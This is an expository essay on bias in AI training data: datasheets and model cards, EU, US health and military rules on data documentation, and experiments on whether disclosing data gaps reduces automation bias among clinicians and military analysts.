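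Developers can test for some of these changes by staging them, such as by asking a team to hide vehicles from the recogniser in an exercise, but this reveals only weaknesses that the team can think of. Analysts can gather evidence about the actual operation only after it begins, by running the system without acting on its answers and checking them against other sources. These checks take time. War on the Rocks reports that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used a language model and the Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the rule of three, analysts would have had to check about 300 independent answers and find no errors to conclude that the error rate was probably below 1%. At that pace the system would have taken about seven hours to propose 300 targets, so a commander who wanted this evidence before striking would have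 had to wait until the checks were complete.

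## Documents and laws that disclose data bias

A commander who cannot wait for such checks depends on other people's records of the system and its data. Four kinds of reader need different things from these records. A developer needs the history of each batch of images, including why someone collected it, to find gaps and shortcuts. A buyer needs counts for each condition to compare them with the planned use. A regulator needs evidence that the counts and test results are true. When an alarm sounds on a winter night, the operator may need to know immediately only that the training set contained no snow.

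Much of this information can come only from the people who gathered the data. Meng's identity showed that nobody can work out from the records alone how far selection has skewed them. Someone has to write down why a drone flew over one valley and not another, or why a doctor ordered a test, ideally at the time.

### Datasheets, model cards and health datasets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They noted that every electronic component comes with a datasheet listing its operating conditions and test results, and proposed that every dataset have one too. Their template has more than fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

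Answers to several of these questions would expose narrow coverage. The dataset's creators state whether it is a sample from a larger set and, if so, what that set is, how they chose the sample, and how they checked that it was representative. They give the period of collection, describe any subgroups and their shares, and say what is missing. They also list tasks the data should not be used for. The creators will often have to answer "unknown" to the sampling question, but a buyer then at least knows that no weighting can restore the true proportions.

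The model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes the trained model. Its most useful field for disclosing data bias is "factors", where developers name the groups of people, instruments and environments that might affect performance. They then report results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors. In the paper's example, a smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for anyone else. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be confidential, but in that case they ask developers to disclose at least how the data are distributed over the relevant groups.

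The STANDING Together recommendations were written for medicine, unlike either template. Published in December 2024 after consultation with more than 350 people in 58 countries, they include 18 recommendations for those who document health datasets and 11 for those who use them. Under the recommendations, documenters explain where the data came from, whom the dataset leaves out and why, how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and which biases they know about. Users identify in advance the groups that may be at risk of harm in their own setting, then report how well the model works for them. Users need to do this because the hospital that collected the data cannot know which groups will matter in another city.

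### An entry for data from one operation

The table sketches a datasheet for an invented dataset from a single air campaign.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train a program that finds rocket launchers in aerial video |
| Source | 61 flights by one type of drone over one province, 3 May to 28 June |
| Reason for the flights | Tips from informants and earlier launches; no flights over randomly chosen areas |
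| Size | 14,200 images, of which 1,900 show a launcher |
| Separate launchers | 23 |
| Terrain | Dry farmland 13,300; town 900; forest and snow 0 |
| Light | Day 12,600; night 1,600 |
| Camera angle | 30° to 50° below the horizontal in every image |
| Missing combinations | No launcher in a town at night |
| Labels | One analyst per image; "launcher" means an approved target; ground inspection confirmed 9 of the 23 |
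| Rejected candidates | Not saved |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating how common launchers are; use in forest, snow or from overhead without new tests |

The row with the number of separate launchers gives a better idea of this dataset's size than the 14,200 combat images a supplier could truthfully advertise. By the rule of three, a program that found all 23 launchers in a test on launchers it had never seen might still miss about 13% of others like them. If developers divided the images at random, the same launchers would appear in both the training and test sets.

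The reason for the flights explains why 13% of the images show a launcher, so that share doesn't measure how common launchers are in the province. According to the row on labels, nobody confirmed 14 of the 23 launchers on the ground, so the program learned to predict what analysts approved. Because no one saved the rejected candidates, a buyer should expect false alarms on harmless things that resemble launchers. To show missing combinations, a datasheet should include a list of uncovered pairs like the one Cody and colleagues compute.

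### How completely people fill them in

Two large surveys examined documents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards. About 74% had information on training, but only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. Xinyu Yang, Liang and James Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section, compared with 8% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on biases and limitations made up only 2% of the text on the cards.

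These surveys are now out of date, and much of what people share on that site is experimental. They also measured only whether a section contained text, not whether the text was true. Still, the pattern is discouraging, because developers described what they had built and mostly left out where it might fail.

Large companies do little better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies made very different choices about disclosure, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scoring 14.

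Public documents on medical devices have similar gaps. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the public summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the supporting studies, and about 82% did not report their ages. The FDA may have seen more data than it published, but a hospital that relies on a summary without these details cannot tell whether the device was tested on patients like its own.

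### The European AI Act

Developers can leave the awkward fields of a voluntary template blank. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes many of those fields compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some police tools. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must examine where the data came from, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

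The Act doesn't specify how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently" representative, or whether "representative" means matching proportions or covering every case. Its reference to a setting of use is more helpful. A company that trained a sepsis model on American patients and wants to sell it in Portugal would have to show that its data suit Portuguese hospitals, however large the dataset.

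The Act also requires different information for different readers. The technical file, which regulators can inspect, must describe the datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics in what the law calls "datasheets". Article 13 requires instructions for the organisations that will use the system, covering its intended purpose, its accuracy, and circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for specific groups and give relevant information about the training data. "Where appropriate" leaves the developer some room to omit these last two items, which a hospital would most like to know.

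None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as law enforcement, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for the products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

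If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital buying a model in 2029 may therefore still receive one whose maker never had to document its data under Article 10. The amended law also lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, and until it does, makers of medical devices will not know exactly which data rules they face.

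The law enforcement entries mostly cover tools that assess individual people, so a program that only forecasts where crime will happen, like the one Lum and Isaac studied in Oakland, might not count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to do so. The Commission's template asks for the main sources, including the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text. The resulting summary is a poor guide to coverage. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one covers everything from one billion to ten trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A copyright holder may learn something from the summary, but an aid agency could not tell from it whether the training data included much about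 displaced people in Sudan.

Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the 2026 amendments to that article did not change this exclusion. The Act therefore does not require a datasheet for a recogniser built only for an air force. If a police force later used the same recogniser, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

### Standards that are still missing

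CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards that are supposed to define "sufficiently representative" in terms an engineer can check. Developers who follow an official European standard may presume they meet the corresponding part of the Act. Council of the EU slides on the programme list separate standards on datasets and bias.

Progress on the standards has been slow. CEN-CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. In early September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still listed the standards on bias and transparency as under development. Developers also get no legal benefit from following a finished standard until the European Commission has reviewed it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

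To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on some drafts if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that drafters will then address any comments from the consultation in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the drafts on datasets and bias are among those being accelerated, and that critics think a smaller drafting group weakens consensus. The objection has some force here, because deciding how many patients from a minority group a dataset needs is partly a question of fairness, and the people most affected seldom sit on drafting committees.

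### American rules for health care

The FDA proposed its own version of these fields in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft recommends that companies describe how they collected their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how the device performs in different groups. It also includes a sample model card. The guidance was still a draft at the start of 2026. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but companies usually follow it because it indicates what reviewers will ask for.

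A second rule reaches clinicians more directly. Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the criteria for including patients in the training data, the demographic make-up of those data, and known risks and out-of-scope uses. Another attribute is the relevance of the training data to the setting in which clinicians will use the tool, which is very close to the central question about representative data. Epic's sepsis model is the kind of tool the rule covers.

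The rule lets a company state that it has no information for some attributes, including validation on outside data. Hospitals can record attributes for tools they buy from other suppliers, but the rule doesn't require those suppliers to provide them. In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed abolishing these model card requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. The requirements stand unless a final rule removes them, but a hospital that wants the information long term would be wise to require it in its contracts.

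### Military policy on training data

The AI Act and the health rules don't cover armed forces, so the main documents for them are their own policies and advice from outside experts. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. AI in such weapons must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which call for deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias and for data sources that staff can audit. But the directive is about weapon systems, so software that only drafts target lists for headquarters officers arguably falls outside it. The Minab strike began with a wrong database entry, not with an autonomous weapon.

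Britain's JSP 936, from November 2024, applies more broadly, to AI throughout defence, whether the software recommends targets or orders spare parts. It implements five principles from 2022, including one on mitigating bias and harm, and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for ensuring that teams comply. Those officers described their first steps in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

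The two outside documents are not binding, but they discuss data more openly. GC REAIM, a commission of experts that the Dutch government set up, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. In the foreword, two Dutch ministers name a mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground as a weakness of military AI. The commission wants developers to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, which would favour recording data provenance during an operation over reconstructing it later.

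SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, also from 2025, explains how biased data can interfere with legal duties. The law of armed conflict has no rule that mentions bias, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A system may mistake men firing guns at a wedding for fighters because its examples of enemy behaviour were groups of young men with weapons. It may also fail to count civilians who have no phones if it treats phone activity as a sign that civilians are present. SIPRI adds that a long war can make data obsolete, as injuries increase the number of people with disabilities and civilians change how they move about.

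SIPRI recommends that states train staff to check for bias when they buy systems, spell out what the law requires, and consider bias when they debate limits on military AI. The first is the most practical, because a ministry has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. But SIPRI uses "bias" only for unintended unfairness towards groups of people. A buyer who used that definition alone would have no reason to ask about the camera angle of missile images, so a procurement checklist also needs the neutral meaning of the word.

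### Three people for the whole Pentagon

A policy also needs people to carry it out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 about the Pentagon's responsible-AI work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), in February the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

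The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which carries an NPR report, says that four of the ten told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, though, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that not every project follows the guidelines, which the Pentagon issued as a memo in 2021 and never made a formal instruction.

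The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of CSET replied to this kind of argument in Military Times, saying that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. For training data he is surely right, because a military has little use for a recogniser that fails in snow.

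### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could oblige states to document and test their data, but no such treaty is close. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its parties gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group had already agreed on elements of the instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

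About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before.

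Even a binding instrument on autonomous weapons might contain little about training data. SIPRI found in 2025 that states often raised bias in these talks but that the documents they agreed on did not reflect it. Such an instrument would probably also exclude software that advises human officers, and most of the systems in the military cases covered here reportedly worked that way.

### Secrecy, privacy and trade secrets

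Armed forces have a serious reason not to publish datasheets. If an enemy learned that the invented dataset contains no forest, it would move its launchers into forests. The flight dates and places could also reveal who had informed on whom. A ministry could not solve this by publishing only the flattering fields, because an enemy would draw conclusions from what was left out.

Small numbers cause a similar difficulty in medicine. A datasheet that mentions a single patient of a certain age with a rare disease may identify that person. Hospitals usually avoid this by merging small groups, which hides the groups with the least data. They could instead report the size of each small group as "fewer than ten", which protects the patient and still lets the buyer see where data is scarce.

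Checking for unfairness may also require sensitive facts, such as ethnicity, that a hospital is not free to use. The European Union eased this problem in 2026 with a new Article 4a, which allows developers, and now also organisations that use AI systems, to process such data to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They may not pass the data to other parties and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect patients, but they also prevent an outside auditor from repeating the check with the same data, and a hospital that tests a model every year may have to collect the data again each time.

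Companies object that their choice of data is a trade secret. That is plausible for a list of sources, which competitors could copy and copyright holders could use in court. It is less convincing for the number of patients over 80 or the range of camera angles, since a rival couldn't learn from these figures how to obtain the data. IBM's score on the transparency index suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although companies in fiercer competition may be harmed more by disclosure.

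The usual reply to all three objections is that different readers can get different versions. For the invented dataset, the developer and the government's own reviewers would see the full record, including flight logs. An allied force that wanted to buy the system would get the counts and test results for each condition, without places or dates. Operators would get a short note that the system has been tested on dry farmland at angles of 30° to 50°, but not in forest or snow. The public would learn that the system exists, what it is for and who has reviewed its data.

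Civilian law already gives different readers different levels of detail. Under the AI Act, regulators can see technical files but must keep them confidential, users receive instructions, and the public can consult a database of high-risk systems, except for a closed section on police systems. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central government departments must use for many of their tools, has a short plain summary and a longer technical part with a field on how complete and representative the data are.

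The operator's version is the hardest to protect because it lists the gaps and travels closest to the enemy. But withholding it would leave soldiers relying on the system where it fails. Developers could instead build the limits into the software, as Shaya suggested for radar angles, so that the system sends an image of a forest to an analyst without anyone carrying a list. An enemy might still find the limits by testing captured software or by noticing which launchers survived.

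The confidential tier also needs competent reviewers. When only three reviewers cover more than 300 projects, and they work for the ministry that wants the system, outsiders have little reason to trust a statement that the data has been checked. Parliamentary committees or outside experts with security clearance could do some of this work. None of the tiers includes people who live where the system will operate, although they may know better than anyone that farmers there carry rifles or store pipes in their yards. A ministry can ask people from the region about such customs without showing them the dataset.

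Information can also get lost between versions, just as the analyst's comment on the school in Minab never reached the official database. If developers write the operator's card once and then update only the full datasheet, the card will go out of date. Generating every version from a single master record would prevent this, provided each copy carries a date and someone withdraws the old ones.

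## Whether disclosure changes how people rely on a system

Even an accurate, current note about a gap in the training data may not change anyone's decision. Suppose an image recogniser was never trained on images of snow, and its developers have documented this. On a snowy night, the note helps an operator only if it reaches them, they notice it, they realise that it applies to the image on the screen, and they have the time and authority to act on it. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

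In experiments, researchers usually put the disclosed information in front of people. In a real organisation, people may never see it, so disclosure can fail at this first step as well as at later ones.

### Reports that omitted where a finding came from

In late 2024 The Washington Post reported on Israeli military intelligence's use of AI, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Former officials said that senior commanders could not tell whether a finding came from human analysts or an algorithm, because the reports they received did not indicate the source. Individual analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," said one former official, who doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew the difference.

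This mattered because an internal military audit had found that some tools for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. A leader who had read the audit could not have applied it without knowing which findings in a report came from those tools, and one extra field in each report would have been enough to show this.

The account depends on unnamed sources, several of whom disliked the unit's turn towards AI. The Israeli military replied that an officer must approve every recommendation and that the tools had made its work more accurate. Neither point answers the complaint, which is about what senior leaders learned from the finished reports.

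### Looking at training data without noticing the gap

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested the second step in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). In three online experiments, 769 members of the public saw examples of the images used to train a program that recognises facial expressions. In some versions the happy faces were white and the sad ones Black, while in others all the faces were white. The researchers then asked participants whether the program treated every racial group equally.

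Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, mainly when Black faces represented unhappy emotions. When the program made more mistakes on Black faces, people noticed, but they then judged it by those mistakes and ignored the training data. Users of a high-stakes system cannot safely wait for mistakes to reveal bias, and in war they may never learn that a mistake was made.

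The participants had to find the pattern in the images themselves, so the study shows only that displaying training data is a poor way to disclose bias. People might still notice a sentence such as "all the happy faces are white".

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) instead gave people a written summary of how the data were collected, who was in them and what problems they had. The summary used a question-and-answer format adapted from datasheets. Twenty-seven participants, from beginners to people with machine learning experience, read summaries for four imaginary systems. Two summaries described data with obvious problems, such as small samples and lopsided demographics. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 26.5 for those two systems and 31 for the two with balanced data. Machine learning experience made no significant difference.

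The summaries may have caused this gap, but people may also trust bail software less regardless of its data. The systems with flawed data were always for bail decisions and reading facial expressions, while those with balanced data were for university admissions and speech recognition. The study also had no group without summaries, and it measured opinions rather than decisions.

The interviews show more about how people used the summaries. Twenty-two participants said the content affected their trust, but five said they trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation. A datasheet could reassure people like them even if it listed many serious faults in the data. Two participants, both with machine learning experience, compared their own group's share of the data with the rest to judge whether a system would work for them. An operator who reads that the training set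 contains no snow has to reason the same way to decide not to trust a snowy image.

Good documentation of one feature may also make people overlook faults in another. In a separate study by Chen and Sundar, accurate labels on the training images made people trust a system more. Penn State reports that when the system then showed signs of bias, some aspects of their trust fell and others stayed high.

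### Automation bias, and why general warnings do little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a workshop that the recogniser has labelled a launcher, despite seeing signs that it is a workshop. An analyst makes an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the recogniser did not flag it.

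Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce accuracy, even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, more training also gave strong protection, but only 20 residents took part.

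Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence that a system is accurate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and the error rate later in the experiment was 30%. But few people make this calculation while reading mammograms, and a run of correct suggestions is more vivid than a statement in a manual.

A warning that "the system can make mistakes" has a further weakness, because it gives no reason to treat one case differently from another. Suppose the recogniser is right on 95% of desert images and 45% of snow images, and an operator working alone is right on 75% of both. Of 1,000 images, 100 show snow and the rest show desert. An operator who always follows the recogniser gets 900 right, and one who always ignores it gets 750 right. An operator convinced by a general warning that the recogniser is wrong one time in ten therefore still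 does better by always following it than by always ignoring it. An operator who knows that the recogniser is often wrong on snow images can follow it in the desert and use their own judgement in snow, and will get 930 right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission that included a general warning of this kind. The 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to remember which symbol one image had carried. A robot introduced as a partner told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. It then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They were more likely to change their answer when they had initially been unsure.

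Every participant heard the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced overtrust, only that it did not prevent it. General training in AI may not prevent it either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received wrong advice on three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice.

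### Explanations that people could see but not use

More specific information should help more, provided people understand it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction.

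Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

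University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. The fault was visible on the screen, but clinicians had to work out from a coloured patch that the model had based its prediction on age and that the prediction was therefore worthless. No one told them this in words, so the trial does not rule out that a plain statement would have worked.

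Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### Softer wording, and the risk of rejecting sound advice

Developers can also make advice less forceful, so that people find it easier to disagree. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call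 the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants had no AI. The others received advice from either an unbiased model or a biased one, which recommended calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Some of them saw the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

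Without AI, participants treated the groups about equally. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. With biased flags, these ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1. The confidence intervals for 1.54 and 1.12 overlap widely, so the result for race is weak on its own. The difference in how far clinicians followed the model is clearer, since a biased instruction to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

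The softer wording also weakened advice from the unbiased model. An instruction from that model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57. A clinician who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases would do so in 54% after an instruction and 40% after a flag. Among non-experts, the odds ratio dropped from 2.87 for an instruction to 1.18 for a flag, which is too close to 1 to show any effect. The drop is less certain for clinicians, because their two confidence intervals overlap.

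People may therefore have avoided the bias partly by paying less attention to the model. Clinicians did follow unbiased flags and ignore biased ones, but Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model recommended calling the police implausibly often. The study did not measure whether decisions were correct, so it cannot show how much good advice people ignored. Participants were also not told that a model was biased, so the study tested the effect of wording rather than disclosure.

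A related risk is algorithm aversion, which *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes as a preference for human judgement after seeing an algorithm make errors, even when the algorithm is better on average. A warning could have the same effect as a visible error. In the earlier example, an operator who was alarmed by the problem with snow and ignored the recogniser everywhere would get 150 fewer correct answers than one who had never heard of the problem.

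### Four ways to tell the user

Disclosure is most demanding when people read it beforehand, because they must remember it and apply it later. A datasheet helped developers in a 2021 study by Karen Boyd. Of 23 machine learning engineers who worked with a deliberately problematic dataset, the 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the rest, but they had it open as they worked. Anik and Bunt measured ordinary users' trust just after they read the disclosure. Neither study tested whether an operator who reads a datasheet in training makes a better decision weeks later.

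A table of performance by condition gives the operator the figures that made the difference in the desert and snow example. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2023 with 225 people who judged product reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. Descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of case could make people more accurate, both by helping them spot its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. This is encouraging because it addresses both overtrust and undue distrust. But a table helps only if the user recognises which condition applies and the table covers it, which requires test data from that condition, such as images of snow.

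A warning attached to a specific output saves the user from looking up the right row in a table. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

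However, the warning has to appear on the right cases. A warning based on the model's own confidence would have failed with the Air Force recogniser, which estimated its own accuracy at 90%. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could trigger the warning instead, but most of its alarms may be false, and people learn to dismiss frequent alarms. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of them for good reason. Advice during use can also irritate people. Penn State reports that coaching users of an image generator made them more aware of bias but also more frustrated.

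Users have the least to do when a system declines to answer outside its coverage, because they don't need to notice or interpret anything. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several ways of dividing work between a model and doctors on chest X-rays of patients with severe lung failure. The model alone was right 84.7% of the time and doctors alone 80.8%. When the model answered first and passed uncertain cases to a doctor, accuracy was 86.9%, and the model handled up to 79% of the X-rays. These results support deferral when the model is uncertain. Shaya suggested a different rule for radar, refusing every image from an angle or terrain missing from the training set, but presented no test of it on users.

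How well people handle a case also depends on what the system tells them when it hands the case over. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people working with wildlife photographs did best when they learned that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its guess. People who take over may also repeat the system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

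### From clinicians and laypeople to military staff

Automation bias probably affects military staff too, since it appears in radiologists, doctors and laypeople doing very different tasks. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. Sixty-two US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again.

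No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The advice also concerned values rather than facts, and nobody told the cadets of a fault in the adviser. The study suggests that a machine can influence future officers, but it isn't evidence that they would ignore a warning about the machine's training data.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to testing disclosure in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants made identifications in a national security scenario with help from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers varied how they described the helper's testing and training. Both the description and participants' knowledge of AI affected how much they relied on the help. Those who knew least were slightly averse to AI help, those with a little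 knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short briefing could therefore make staff more trusting. But the researchers studied members of the public, partly to avoid the effects of expert training.

The study's participants and military analysts differ even more in the time they have than in who they are. Anik and Bunt's participants spent an average of 31 minutes reading four summaries and answering questions about them, or nearly eight minutes per summary. The Washington Post reports that Israeli analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target. An analyst who took three minutes would not have had time to read such a summary, let alone check it against the case.

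Pressure can also weaken the rules that give people time. According to the same investigation, Israel's military at first required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender but reduced this to one when the war began, and in some cases soldiers attacked with none. Pressure would probably also weaken any disclosure that depends on extra checking. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly approved some strikes despite warnings about outdated records.

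Rank can keep people from acting even when they have time. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon worried that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question" a confident wrong answer. A junior analyst may find it even harder if a commander is waiting for targets. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) recommends practical guidance and training so that staff assess a system's output critically. Training is unlikely to help much unless the analyst also has the authority to stop an approval.

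Armed forces can test this on their own analysts instead of relying on studies of clinicians. In an exercise, a force could give half its analysts a warning about snow, insert known errors, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 60% to 45%, it would need about 170 independent decisions on wrong answers in each group. It would need a similar number on right answers to see whether the warning made analysts reject good advice. Decisions by the same analyst are not fully independent, so the force would need more than this.
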